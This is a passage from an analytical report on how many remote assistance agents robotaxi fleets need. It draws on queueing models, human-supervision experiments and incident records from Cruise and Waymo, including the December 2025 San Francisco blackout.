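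To test a sudden emergency, Goodall added a million vehicles to the peak hour, as if people were fleeing a terrorist attack. During the day, 16% of requests would wait, for less than a second on average; at night, 57% would wait, for about 8 seconds. These short waits depend on the extra vehicles requesting help at the usual rate of once every 397 hours. The test therefore represents heavier traffic, but not the roadblocks or network failures that would make driving harder for all of the cars at once. If a million vehicles each sent one 5-minute request at the same moment, the day shift would need about 15 hours to answer them, even if it handled no other requests.

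*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) comes closer to this case. It considers how a government could keep automated vehicles off the roads in an emergency such as the 2013 search for the Boston Marathon bombers, when authorities asked residents to stay at home. Officials could jam wireless signals, mark roads as closed on digital maps, or put out traffic cones that the software will not pass. Passengers in cars without steering wheels would then need remote drivers to move the cars.

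On average, 12 million vehicles are on American roads at any moment, 147,000 of them in Boston. Goodall concluded that the 19,072 operators couldn't drive all of Boston's vehicles at once, let alone the country's. The true shortage would be greater because most operators are off duty at any given moment. The 5,600 on the day shift could drive about 4% of Boston's vehicles at once. If each trip took the national average of about 20 minutes, they would need about nine hours to move all 147,000, and no one else in the country could get help during that time.

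### When operators drive the whole trip

Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) show in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* how much more labour remote driving takes than remote assistance. They simulated trucks in the Dutch province of South Holland with no one in the cab and an operator driving every trip remotely. This saved labour because operators could switch to another truck while one was being loaded or unloaded.

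The researchers used a freight model calibrated on records from Dutch truck owners to generate about 124,000 delivery tours for an average day. They assigned 1% of these tours to remote driving. Before each trip, an operator needed up to 3 minutes to take over the truck. Operators could drive for at most 4.5 hours before a 45-minute rest, which they could split into shorter breaks. The researchers ran 360 scenarios, varying the number of operators, the takeover time, the starting hour and the length of the working day.

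With 0.6 operators per truck, there was almost no delay. With 0.5, trucks waited an average of 4 to 10 minutes and completed about 95% of the planned distance by the usual finishing time. Ratios of 0.4 to 0.5 were workable for companies willing to accept small delays. At 0.3, trucks that had to queue waited an average of 85 minutes in a nine-hour shift that started at 5 a.m. and had 3-minute takeovers.

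The closed-queue formula explains why the limit is near 0.5 operators per truck. An average tour lasted 7.4 hours and included 3.7 hours of driving, so each truck needed an operator half the time. The extra 0.1 covers rest breaks, takeovers and the morning peak. When the centre worked around the clock, 0.3 operators per truck became feasible, with average waits of 4 to 12 minutes, because tours were spread over more hours and fewer trucks needed an operator at once.

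The workable ratios of 0.3 to 0.6 operators per truck mean that each operator supports 1.7 to 3.3 trucks, compared with 50 to 106 vehicles per agent in the first example. Robotaxis have shorter stops than delivery trucks, so a company driving its robotaxis remotely would probably support even fewer vehicles per operator. A company that staffs for occasional 30-second requests also risks having too few people if a mass event leaves cars unable to use advice, because each car would then occupy a person for as long as it took to drive it out of the way.

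### What the models leave out

The calculations above treat agents as interchangeable, but Waymo reserves crashes and contact with police for a specialist team. Daw and colleagues left differences in operators' skills to future work. Dividing a pool of agents makes each part less efficient. If a fifth of the load of 25 required specialists, the square-root rule would give 10 specialists and 29 other agents, or 39 in total instead of 35. If the problem in the mass event required a certificate that only half of the 70 agents held, the wait would be the 16.9 minutes calculated for 35 agents, and the other 35 would be idle.

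The models also leave out the effects of congestion. A stopped robotaxi may trap others behind it, and an agent may need longer to find a path through a junction full of stationary cars. If congestion raised the average time to handle a request from 1 minute to 1.5, the wait with 70 agents would almost double, from 5.4 minutes to 10.6, and the longer queue could cause more congestion. Helping the car at the front of a line may also free five behind it, but Madadi and colleagues' simulation and the batch-arrival model both serve requests in the order they arrive, so neither gives priority to cars that are blocking others.

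Adding remote agents doesn't shorten the wait for cars that have lost their connection, because someone has to travel to each one. Blackouts can disable mobile networks, and Goodall's lockdown paper lists deliberate jamming as one way to stop automated vehicles. If 40 of the 800 vehicles were out of contact and ten field workers each needed 30 minutes per car, clearing them all would take two hours, assuming the workers could get through the traffic.

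Passengers also call to ask whether they should get out, and police officers and fire crews call about cars in their way. These calls increase at the same time as the vehicles' requests, and may need the company's most experienced people. If passengers in 80 of the 800 cars each talked to an agent for 3 minutes, their calls would take as much time as 240 requests from vehicles.

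## What experiments show about one person helping many vehicles

The staffing models above treat the time an agent spends on each request as fixed. In experiments, that time rises as a person takes on more machines, and people also overlook machines that need help and interfere with ones that don't. The earliest evidence comes from simulated robots and military drones. More recent experiments involve road vehicles, and in most of them volunteers watch recorded or simulated traffic.

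### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can keep working. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from how long a robot works acceptably without attention and how long a person needs to get it going again:

fan-out = (time unaided ÷ time per interaction) + 1

If a robotaxi drives for 10 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds, an agent can help 20 other cars before the first one needs help again. The fan-out is therefore 21. This assumes that each request arrives just as the agent finishes the last one, so 21 is an upper limit.

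In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how many robots one person can operate at once by counting how many were moving on average. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes. Each person had 18 simulated robots and had to find ten targets in a maze.

| Type of robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
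| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a way around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Smarter robots and easier mazes both raised fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once. A smaller display lowered it because people had to scroll to see the whole maze, even though the robots were no worse. A robotaxi company could therefore raise the number of vehicles each remote agent supports by improving the agents' screens as well as its driving software.

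Slower robots take longer to run into trouble, so one person can manage more of them. When Olsen and Wood cut the bouncing robots to a fifth of their top speed, fan-out rose from 1.6 to 4.4, but the effort per interaction also rose by nearly 40%. They attributed the extra effort to deciding which robot needs attention and recalling what it was doing, both of which grow with the number of robots. The other two parts of the job are solving the problem and entering the command. In a robotaxi pool, software decides which car an agent helps next, but the agent still has to work out what is happening around a car they may never have dealt with before.

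People also step in before a machine needs them. Olsen and Wood's participants redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and often gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) built a model that separates how long a robot can run unaided from how long its user thinks it can, and found that the older models overestimated fan-out. This matters a good deal for anyone who watches cars continuously, but less for agents who wait for a car to request help.

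### Waiting and noticing

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = time unaided ÷ (time per interaction + waiting time) + 1

In the robotaxi example, suppose the 30 seconds covered only solving the problem and entering the advice. If the agent needs another 20 seconds to understand the scene, fan-out falls from 21 to 13. If each car also waits an average of 10 seconds for attention, fan-out falls to 11.

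In an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, they completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. Operators took 82 seconds on average to send a solution after selecting an aircraft with a problem. Aircraft in a queue waited 35 seconds, and those whose problems the operator had failed to notice waited 264 seconds.

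Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. The reduction was smallest with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. Some operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the aircraft.

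Those percentages shouldn't be applied directly to robotaxis, partly because only three people used each version of the software. More importantly, a robotaxi sends a request for help and software assigns it, which should eliminate most of the unnoticed waits. A car that fails to detect that it is in trouble could still wait unnoticed, because there may be no one watching it. The formula also counts the time an aircraft waits in a queue as operator time, even though the operator is busy with another aircraft. It therefore estimates how many machines a person can serve promptly, which is fewer than the number they could eventually serve.

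Cummings and Mitchell also cite several earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the first staffing example in the previous section, agents were busy 71% of the time with 3,000 vehicles and 89% with 30,000. If a company kept agents busy no more than 70% of the time, the smaller fleet would have 83 vehicles per agent instead of 86, and the larger one 84 instead of 106, so growing tenfold would barely increase the number of vehicles each agent supports. The threshold may be different for people who answer short requests one at a time, but a company that plans to keep its agents busy for 89% of a shift should have evidence that they can cope.

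### Watching three to nine cars

Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, studied monitoring separately from the rest of the job. Their 24 participants watched three, five, seven or nine cars on one large screen, in 15-minute trials based on traffic in Coventry, England. They had to spot stuck cars and hand them to a fictional second operator. Participants understood the situation best with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. They could manage nine for a while without performing significantly worse.

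With only three cars, people tended to micromanage: they mistook ordinary stops for problems and handed over cars that would have moved off without help. An agent with spare time might do the same, and each needless handover would take up a colleague's time.

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a second paper on the experiment, examines what prompted people to step in. The longer a car stood still, the more likely they were to intervene, whether or not it needed help. More than half of the needless interventions occurred while passengers were getting in or out, at stops averaging 45 seconds. Normally the border around a car's video turned amber after the car had been stationary for 10 seconds. When the researchers switched this alert off, people intervened more often, apparently because the amber border had reassured them that the car had detected the stop. The researchers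 had expected people to miss problems without the alert.

The car's message had the strongest influence on whether participants helped. When a car asked for help, participants provided it 92% of the time, and when it did not ask, they left it alone 94% of the time. Many of the cars that didn't ask were waiting at traffic lights or in congestion, so the 94% figure doesn't measure how often people would miss a stuck car that failed to report its trouble. The results do suggest that a human monitor is only partly an independent check on the car's judgment. Some participants also told Coventry University researchers that too many messages became distracting.

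The best result, five to seven cars, is far below the 40 vehicles per agent that WeRide reports. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of research on remote operation, criticises commercial plans for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles. The criticism is fair if the person has to watch every vehicle, because 30 is more than three times the largest number in the Coventry trials. If the person only answers requests, those trials don't establish a limit on how many cars one person can support.

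### Understanding an unfamiliar scene

An agent who opens a request must quickly learn where the car is, what is blocking it and what people nearby are about to do. Psychologists call this situation awareness. For *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) recruited ten British drivers online and showed each eight videos of real roads. When a video stopped, the drivers described aloud what was happening and what could happen next.

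Researchers often treat awareness as a sequence of perceiving, understanding and then predicting, but the drivers mixed understanding and prediction. The task had no score or time limit, so it shows what people attend to but not how long an agent needs before giving sound advice.

Mutzenich (2022) tested ways of presenting a scene in her doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*. In one experiment, people made faster and more accurate choices when they watched 360-degree video in a headset rather than on a screen. In another, adding a rear-view camera feed made people's awareness worse. More information can therefore slow an agent down, and companies that give agents several camera views should test whether each one helps.

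### Too many requests, or too few

In a German Aerospace Center study, *Understanding Effects and Physiological Correlates of Operator Workload Across Remote Assistance Scenarios*, participants' heart rate and heart rate variability changed with how often tasks arrived. The number of peaks in their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, changed with how complex the tasks were. A company could use such signals to send help to an agent under strain, although a faster heartbeat doesn't show that the agent's advice is getting worse.

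In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), 23 participants handled up to four simultaneous requests from cars at road works, using three different ways of guiding the cars. The paper also raises an older question about what happens to an operator's other vehicles when one needs full attention. If each agent had a fixed group of 43 cars, one serious problem would leave the other 42 without cover. In a shared pool of 70 agents, the same problem would remove about 1% of capacity.

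A pool agent gets one request at a time, so during a mass event they would work without a break. In the example of 800 vehicles, each of the 70 agents would handle 60 requests an hour for as long as the event lasted. The Coventry trials lasted 15 minutes and the aircraft sessions 30 minutes, so neither shows how good an agent's judgment would be after three hours at that pace.

Fewer studies have examined low workload. The Coventry experiment measured needless interventions with three cars. Newcastle University (2024) reported that remote drivers who had become disengaged while monitoring an automated vehicle took 4.2 seconds longer to make critical decisions. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 56 metres in that time. If an agent were advising a stopped car, the same delay would only add about four seconds to the wait.

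The claim that operators lose skill is an inference from aviation and process control, where pilots and plant operators who seldom work by hand may be out of practice when the automation fails. Cummings and Mitchell list boredom, complacency and fading skills among the drawbacks of automation, but they take these from earlier research, and a half-hour session is too short for skills to fade.

A rough calculation shows why it could apply to robotaxis. A kind of failure that happened once every million miles would occur four times a week at Waymo's February mileage. If the company has about 350 agents, as estimated earlier, each would see this failure about once every 20 months, and better software would make it rarer still. If a specialist team of 70 took all of these cases, each member would see one about every four months. That is a good reason to have such a team, even though splitting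 the pool makes it less efficient. Regular simulator practice could also help.

Experiments that vary the time between requests may provide direct evidence. Chen, Korver and Phillips (2025) planned such an experiment in *NAVI*, a student project at Iowa State University. They also planned to test whether specialising by task or location helps, but the project had only reached pilot testing.

### Delay

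Companies' typical one-way delays reach about 300 milliseconds. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based its warning about delays of that length on a 2019 paper on remote driving by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 4 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver would be steering by an image from 4 metres back. At 10 miles per hour, the limit for Tesla's remote driving, the gap is 1.3 metres. There is no such gap when an agent advises a stationary car.

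The effect of delay on remote operation in a simulator may depend on what people know about it. In *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), participants who noticed an unannounced change in delay seemed more frustrated, but the researchers judged their performance "good enough" and called for studies in real operations.

### Volunteers and trained agents

Trained agents might do much better than the people in these experiments, such as Mutzenich's ten drivers, who watched silent videos on their own computers. Interiano told Markey that Aurora requires applicants to have at least five years of driving history. Recruits then take courses, shadow colleagues, practise with assistance and pass skill assessments. Aurora also limits personal devices and irrelevant conversation in the room where agents work.

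Other differences could make the laboratory results too favourable. In the Coventry trials each car had a problem about every ten minutes, so someone watching nine cars could expect almost one problem a minute. It is easier to stay alert for 15 minutes at that pace than through a quiet 12-hour night shift. Volunteers also know that a wrong answer can't hurt anyone, which might make them calmer than a real agent, or more careless. Olsen and Wood found that some paid participants hardly tried until there were prizes to win.

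The experiments are therefore more useful for choosing between two screens or two kinds of alert than for deciding how many vehicles an agent should support. Companies have better data for that decision. Aurora records every assistance session under the agent's user ID, so it could compare answer times and errors in the first and last hours of a shift, or on busy and quiet nights. If companies published such comparisons, outsiders could tell whether agents are more likely to make mistakes like the one a Waymo agent made about a stopped school bus when they are rushed, tired or out of practice.

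## What incidents with single vehicles show

Unlike the experiments, reports on individual incidents describe trained agents helping real cars. They suggest that more agents on duty would have changed few of the outcomes. The most serious failure was over within nine seconds, and in several others the car needed someone there in person.

### Nine seconds in San Francisco

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian near 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

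The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent looked for the technical cause of the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports' timelines, so readers can compare the car's movements with what remote staff saw.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Car | Remote staff |
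|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane | Nobody is monitoring the robotaxi continuously |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and records a side impact | – |
| 1.78 | Stops | – |
| 1.83 | Starts moving again, dragging her | – |
| Within 5 | Still pulling over | Agents in Arizona connect to video and sound |
| 5.8 | Detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins to stop | Connected |
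| 8.8 | Comes to rest | First input comes after this |

Exponent found that the car moved a second time because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Just before the collision, the pedestrian was so low and close that the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after what it took to be a side collision, the software tried to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but it kept going because its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place.

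Koopman argues from Exponent's calculations that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane, but Exponent concluded that the impact may have been unavoidable. Either way, she was in the lane for only 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, which left no time for remote help.

According to Fortune (2024), the car had begun to pull over by the time a three-second video of the collision reached the agents' screens. One agent described seeing the pedestrian land on the hood and hearing bumps, and another recalled the car already moving to the side. These accounts come from notes that a Cruise employee took more than a week later. Quinn Emanuel could not check them because one agent declined an interview and the other did not reply.

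An extra agent would have made no difference, since the car paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Someone who connected after five seconds had less than four seconds to understand the scene and stop the car. A remote monitor assigned to that one car and given a stop button could perhaps have pressed it in time, even with some transmission delay. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 4.7 seconds before the robotaxi started moving again, and Exponent cites research in which drivers took 2 to 3 seconds to respond to unexpected hazards at night. Such monitoring would take roughly one person per car.

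Koopman thinks Cruise removed its on-board safety drivers too early. He also proposes a cheaper remedy, keeping a car still after a collision until remote staff have assessed the scene. He suspects criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles and told NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, that the car would have stayed still with its new software.

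Koopman's rule would make the number of agents matter more, because a car that had hit something would block its lane until an agent was free. The rule is still worthwhile, because delaying the traffic behind for a minute is much less harmful than dragging someone under a car.

Remote staff also handled the aftermath badly. A bystander's call alerted 911 dispatchers two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called. Eight minutes after the crash, rescuers used the car's communication system to ask an agent to keep the car still. Cruise's incident team initially rated the crash as minor because remote assistance had described it that way, and took two hours to raise the rating to the highest level. These were failures of training and procedure, and more agents following the same procedures would probably have repeated them.

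A less serious crash in Santa Monica, California, was handled better. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked, hit a student and stopped almost immediately in its lane. A remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The student reported minor injuries.

The Cruise reports warrant some caution. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report barely describes General Motors' role. Exponent also worked for Cruise, and its published analysis has many redactions. The timings are probably more reliable than the judgments about people's intentions, because they come largely from the car's recorded data and do little to make Cruise look good.

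### A wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop in that situation, and an empty oncoming Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

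Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with its stop arms still out, and the car behind did the same. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and there was no crash.

The companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice. That assurance is most convincing when the software can check the advice against something it detects, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. In Austin, the software had requested help with interpreting the bus itself, so it could have rejected the agent's answer only by using its own interpretation instead.

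As a safeguard, Waymo could require two agents to answer "no" before the car moves, because a wrong "no" could send it past children crossing the road, whereas a wrong "yes" holds up an empty car for perhaps half a minute. If agents got one such question in 100 wrong, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases. The real benefit would be smaller, because a poor camera view could mislead both agents. A second check would also take more agent time, so staffing affects the quality of advice as well as its speed.

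We don't know whether the agent was rushed, because the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give the time the agent took to answer or the number of requests they had handled in the previous hour. The board is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause. The agent's location rules out one popular explanation here, that such mistakes come from employing people overseas who don't know American roads.

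A slower answer from the agent might have been safer, because the Waymo had stopped correctly and the bus might have left while the car waited.

Agents may have had nothing to do with most of the illegal school bus passes by Waymo vehicles in Austin. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 since the start of the school year before Waymo announced a software recall of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. The agent's mistake came a month later, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported a further pass on 25 March. The NTSB has described an agent's answer in only one of these cases.

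### Cars that police had to move

In August 2025, a fire disrupted traffic on Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California, and a Waymo carrying a passenger got stuck trying to get around stopped cars. Remote assistance tried and failed to get it moving. A Waymo employee then called 911 and asked officers to drive the car away and arrange transport for the passenger, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*. A California Highway Patrol officer drove the car to a car park about 30 minutes after the call, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026).

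The delay here came from getting a person to the car. Waymo has its own roadside staff and local towing partners, but none of them reached the car before the officer moved it. The French cost model allows the same 30 minutes for a whole field visit, including travel, so Waymo would have needed staff unusually close by to do much better.

A remote tool for moving stopped cars might have helped if there was a clear shoulder, but it would have been little use if other vehicles had boxed the car in. The tool that Waymo described in 2026 is limited to 2 miles per hour. At that speed, a car takes just under a minute to travel 50 metres.

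TechCrunch identified at least six cases in which police or firefighters had to take control of a Waymo and move it out of traffic during an emergency. Earlier cases include one in 2024, when San Francisco officers drove a Waymo away from Kamala Harris's motorcade after the car failed to complete a U-turn, according to Police1. In another, in January 2025, two double-parked limousines stopped a Waymo in Chinatown, where it blocked a city bus until someone who appeared to be a police officer drove it away, according to SFist's *Two Stalled Waymos Gummed Up Lurie's Chinatown Inauguration Party* (2025).

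The delay matters most when the car is blocking an ambulance. After a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo stopped sideways across a road while attempting a U-turn. A police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo's specialists, then drove the car away. Waymo told Axios that the episode lasted less than three minutes. No roadside crew could have arrived that quickly unless it was already on the street. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes a similar case in which a deputy constable had to move an empty Waymo that was blocking crews after a fatal gas explosion.

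Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a public hearing in March that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo replied that emergency workers had asked for the ability to move its cars, and that it did not want this to become the default. Both statements appear in Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Waymo is right that an officer beside a car should be able to move it, but Carroll's complaint is about how often officers have to, and Waymo has declined to give the number of removals.

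Sleeping passengers create similar work. Unlike a taxi driver, an agent can't shake a passenger awake and can only talk through the speakers and look through the interior camera. If the passenger doesn't respond, company rules often require the agent to call 911. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026), and only about 3% of them ended with a trip to hospital.

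Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told the newspaper that local governments are "massively subsidizing" the technology. When a police officer moves a car or wakes a passenger, the company avoids paying for a field visit, so having each employee support many vehicles looks cheaper than it is.

### Which failures more agents could prevent

| Incident | Would another free agent have helped? | What else might have helped? |
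|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian | No | Software that keeps the car still after a collision |
| Cruise staff fail to call 911 | Probably not | Training and a clear procedure |
| Waymo passes a school bus | Only as a second opinion | A more accurate answer, or stricter software |
| Waymo stuck on Interstate 280 | No | Field staff nearby, or a way to move the car remotely |
| Waymo blocks an ambulance in Austin | Perhaps, by shortening the officer's wait | Better driving around emergencies |
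| Passenger does not wake | No | Someone nearby to check |

The number of agents matters most when a stopped car is waiting only for an agent's answer, or when someone at the scene is trying to reach the company. Emergency officials have complained that connecting to the company took up to three minutes in some incidents, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. Having more agents on duty could shorten such waits, unless the delay comes from technical steps such as unlocking the car.

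Agents' skill matters when the car relies on their judgment, as it did beside the school bus, or when they must decide whom to call. Having more agents, or more skilled ones, will not help if the car never sends a request. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to companies about automated vehicles that drove through emergency scenes, failed to respond to flares and cones, and obstructed ambulances. A car that fails to recognise such a scene may not request help.

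### What the incident record leaves out

Outsiders mostly hear about failures that block a road, involve the police or appear on video. Nobody reports a problem that an agent clears up in ten seconds, and probably nobody reports a car that waits five minutes on an empty street. Austin's public dashboard listed 172 Waymo incidents from July 2024 to early March 2026, and the city classed about a third of them as safety issues. But the dashboard includes only what residents and city departments report, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026).

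The available evidence also depends on equipment. The Austin bus had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, so the NTSB could reconstruct what happened. Few other street encounters leave evidence that the company doesn't control. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that the federal school bus investigation began with a single media report about a Waymo in Atlanta.

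Companies could fill many of these gaps. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) criticized Cruise for not disclosing how long its unexpected stops lasted, while city records showed incidents lasting from minutes to hours. Reporters have described very few removals of Waymo vehicles, given that the company was providing 400,000 trips a week by February 2026, but others may have gone unreported. After the San Francisco blackout alone, someone had to move more than 60 Waymos.

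Waymo's crash record is much better than these cases might suggest. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. They work for Waymo, and the 85% figure is quite uncertain because serious crashes are rare, but the difference is large.

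That record and the complaints of fire chiefs can both be accurate. A car that stops whenever it is unsure will hit fewer people but block more streets, and crash statistics don't include delayed ambulances or school buses passed without a collision. Crash statistics are also a poor measure of the agents' work, because the car does its own braking and steering. Measuring what agents contribute would require Waymo to publish how often their answers were wrong and how long its cars waited in traffic for them.

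## What happened when many vehicles needed help at once

More agents would have changed few of the failures involving a single car, but Waymo blamed a backlog of requests for much of the trouble in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 of the city's homes and businesses, nearly a third of the total, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went out, and hundreds of robotaxis approached junctions where their software sometimes required an agent's confirmation before they drove on.

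### Noon to night on 20 December

Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, give the most detail. Waymo (2026) submitted the first on 30 January. San Francisco's transport agency submitted the second, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), two weeks later, also on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency management departments.

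News reports give the times of more events. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, reviewed complaints to 311, the city's non-emergency line. A San Francisco Chronicle story, reprinted as Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), quotes text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive.

| Time | On the streets | At Waymo |
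|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First traffic lights go dark | Cars detect them and keep carrying riders |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic | – |
| 2:30 p.m. | A caller reports a stalled Waymo at Divisadero and Geary | – |
| 3:00 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline | Some cars return to depots because Waymo's own buildings are losing power |
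| 4:00 p.m. | – | Waymo tells the Chronicle it is still serving the city |
| 5:00 p.m. | – | Requests far exceed the usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:28 p.m. | Staff ask the hotline to move a Waymo that has stopped an ambulance | – |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo blocking Grant Avenue near a fire, and is still on hold at 5:53 | – |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts Mawakana about the blocked fire engine | – |
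| 5:55 p.m. | Staff ask when a field team will reach the ambulance | Waymo suspends rides and starts parking or recalling cars |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports than at any other time that day | – |
| 8:24 p.m. | – | Mawakana tells Lurie that all the locations are clear |

Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's head of emergency management, told a hearing on 2 March that problems began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. The early reports support her, but they involve only a few cars, and the serious trouble began at about 5 p.m.

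Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that the cars met more and more junctions where the traffic lights were out as the outage continued into the evening. The sun also set a few minutes before 5 p.m. that day. It is harder to tell at night whether a driver on the cross street will stop, so the software might have requested more confirmations, though Waymo has not mentioned darkness as a cause.

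Reports peaked after Waymo suspended service, because the suspension stopped new rides but didn't remove any cars from the road. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, said the company let trips in progress continue so riders would reach their destinations. Every car then had to get through more dark junctions on its way to a parking place or depot. A widely shared video showed Waymos sitting with their lights blinking outside the depot at 14th and Folsom Streets.

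Mawakana wrote at 8:24 p.m. that staff had cleared the locations before 7 p.m. and had promised to inform the mayor. Callers to 311 reported Waymos in the way until just after 10 p.m. These may have been different cars, since she also wrote that teams were finding new locations as they worked.

### How many cars stopped, and for how long

Waymo counted 829 vehicles that operated in the outage area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had 1,593 stoppages, or nearly two per car. The commission defines a stoppage as at least two minutes during which a car cannot proceed without outside help. The county's transport planning agency, SFCTA, mistakenly described the 1,593 stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

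Waymo said that the total includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers, and that only an expert reviewing each stop could establish whether the car needed an agent. But the total doesn't include a car that waited 90 seconds in a junction.

After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the other cars by hand, including some that had parked out of the way. They retrieved 63 cars in total, according to SFCTA's summary of the hearing. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, but the city's records show at least four.

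These figures don't show how long the cars blocked traffic. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, so the cars stood still for more than 53 hours in total. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. It had at first withheld the number of stops too. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026), its lawyer argued on 9 January that the number was a trade secret, because a rival could combine it with a map of the traffic lights that were out to work out how heavily Waymo used its fleet. Waymo released the number three weeks later.

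The city's own count is much smaller, at 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them involved more than one robotaxi. In seven, a Waymo blocked a city bus or other transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was 41 minutes late. The city considers its transit figures far too low because controllers were busy running the service and didn't write everything down.

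### Were there too few agents?

In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement published three days after the blackout, Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo programs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A car "may occasionally request a confirmation check", and it waits until an agent replies. The outage caused a spike in these requests and created a backlog.

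The number of crossings seems too small to have overwhelmed the agents by itself. If half of them took place between 5 and 6 p.m. and each required a 30-second confirmation, an average of 29 agents would have been busy during that hour. Waymo disclosed in February that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide, but it hasn't published the number for that evening, and some would have been helping vehicles in other cities.

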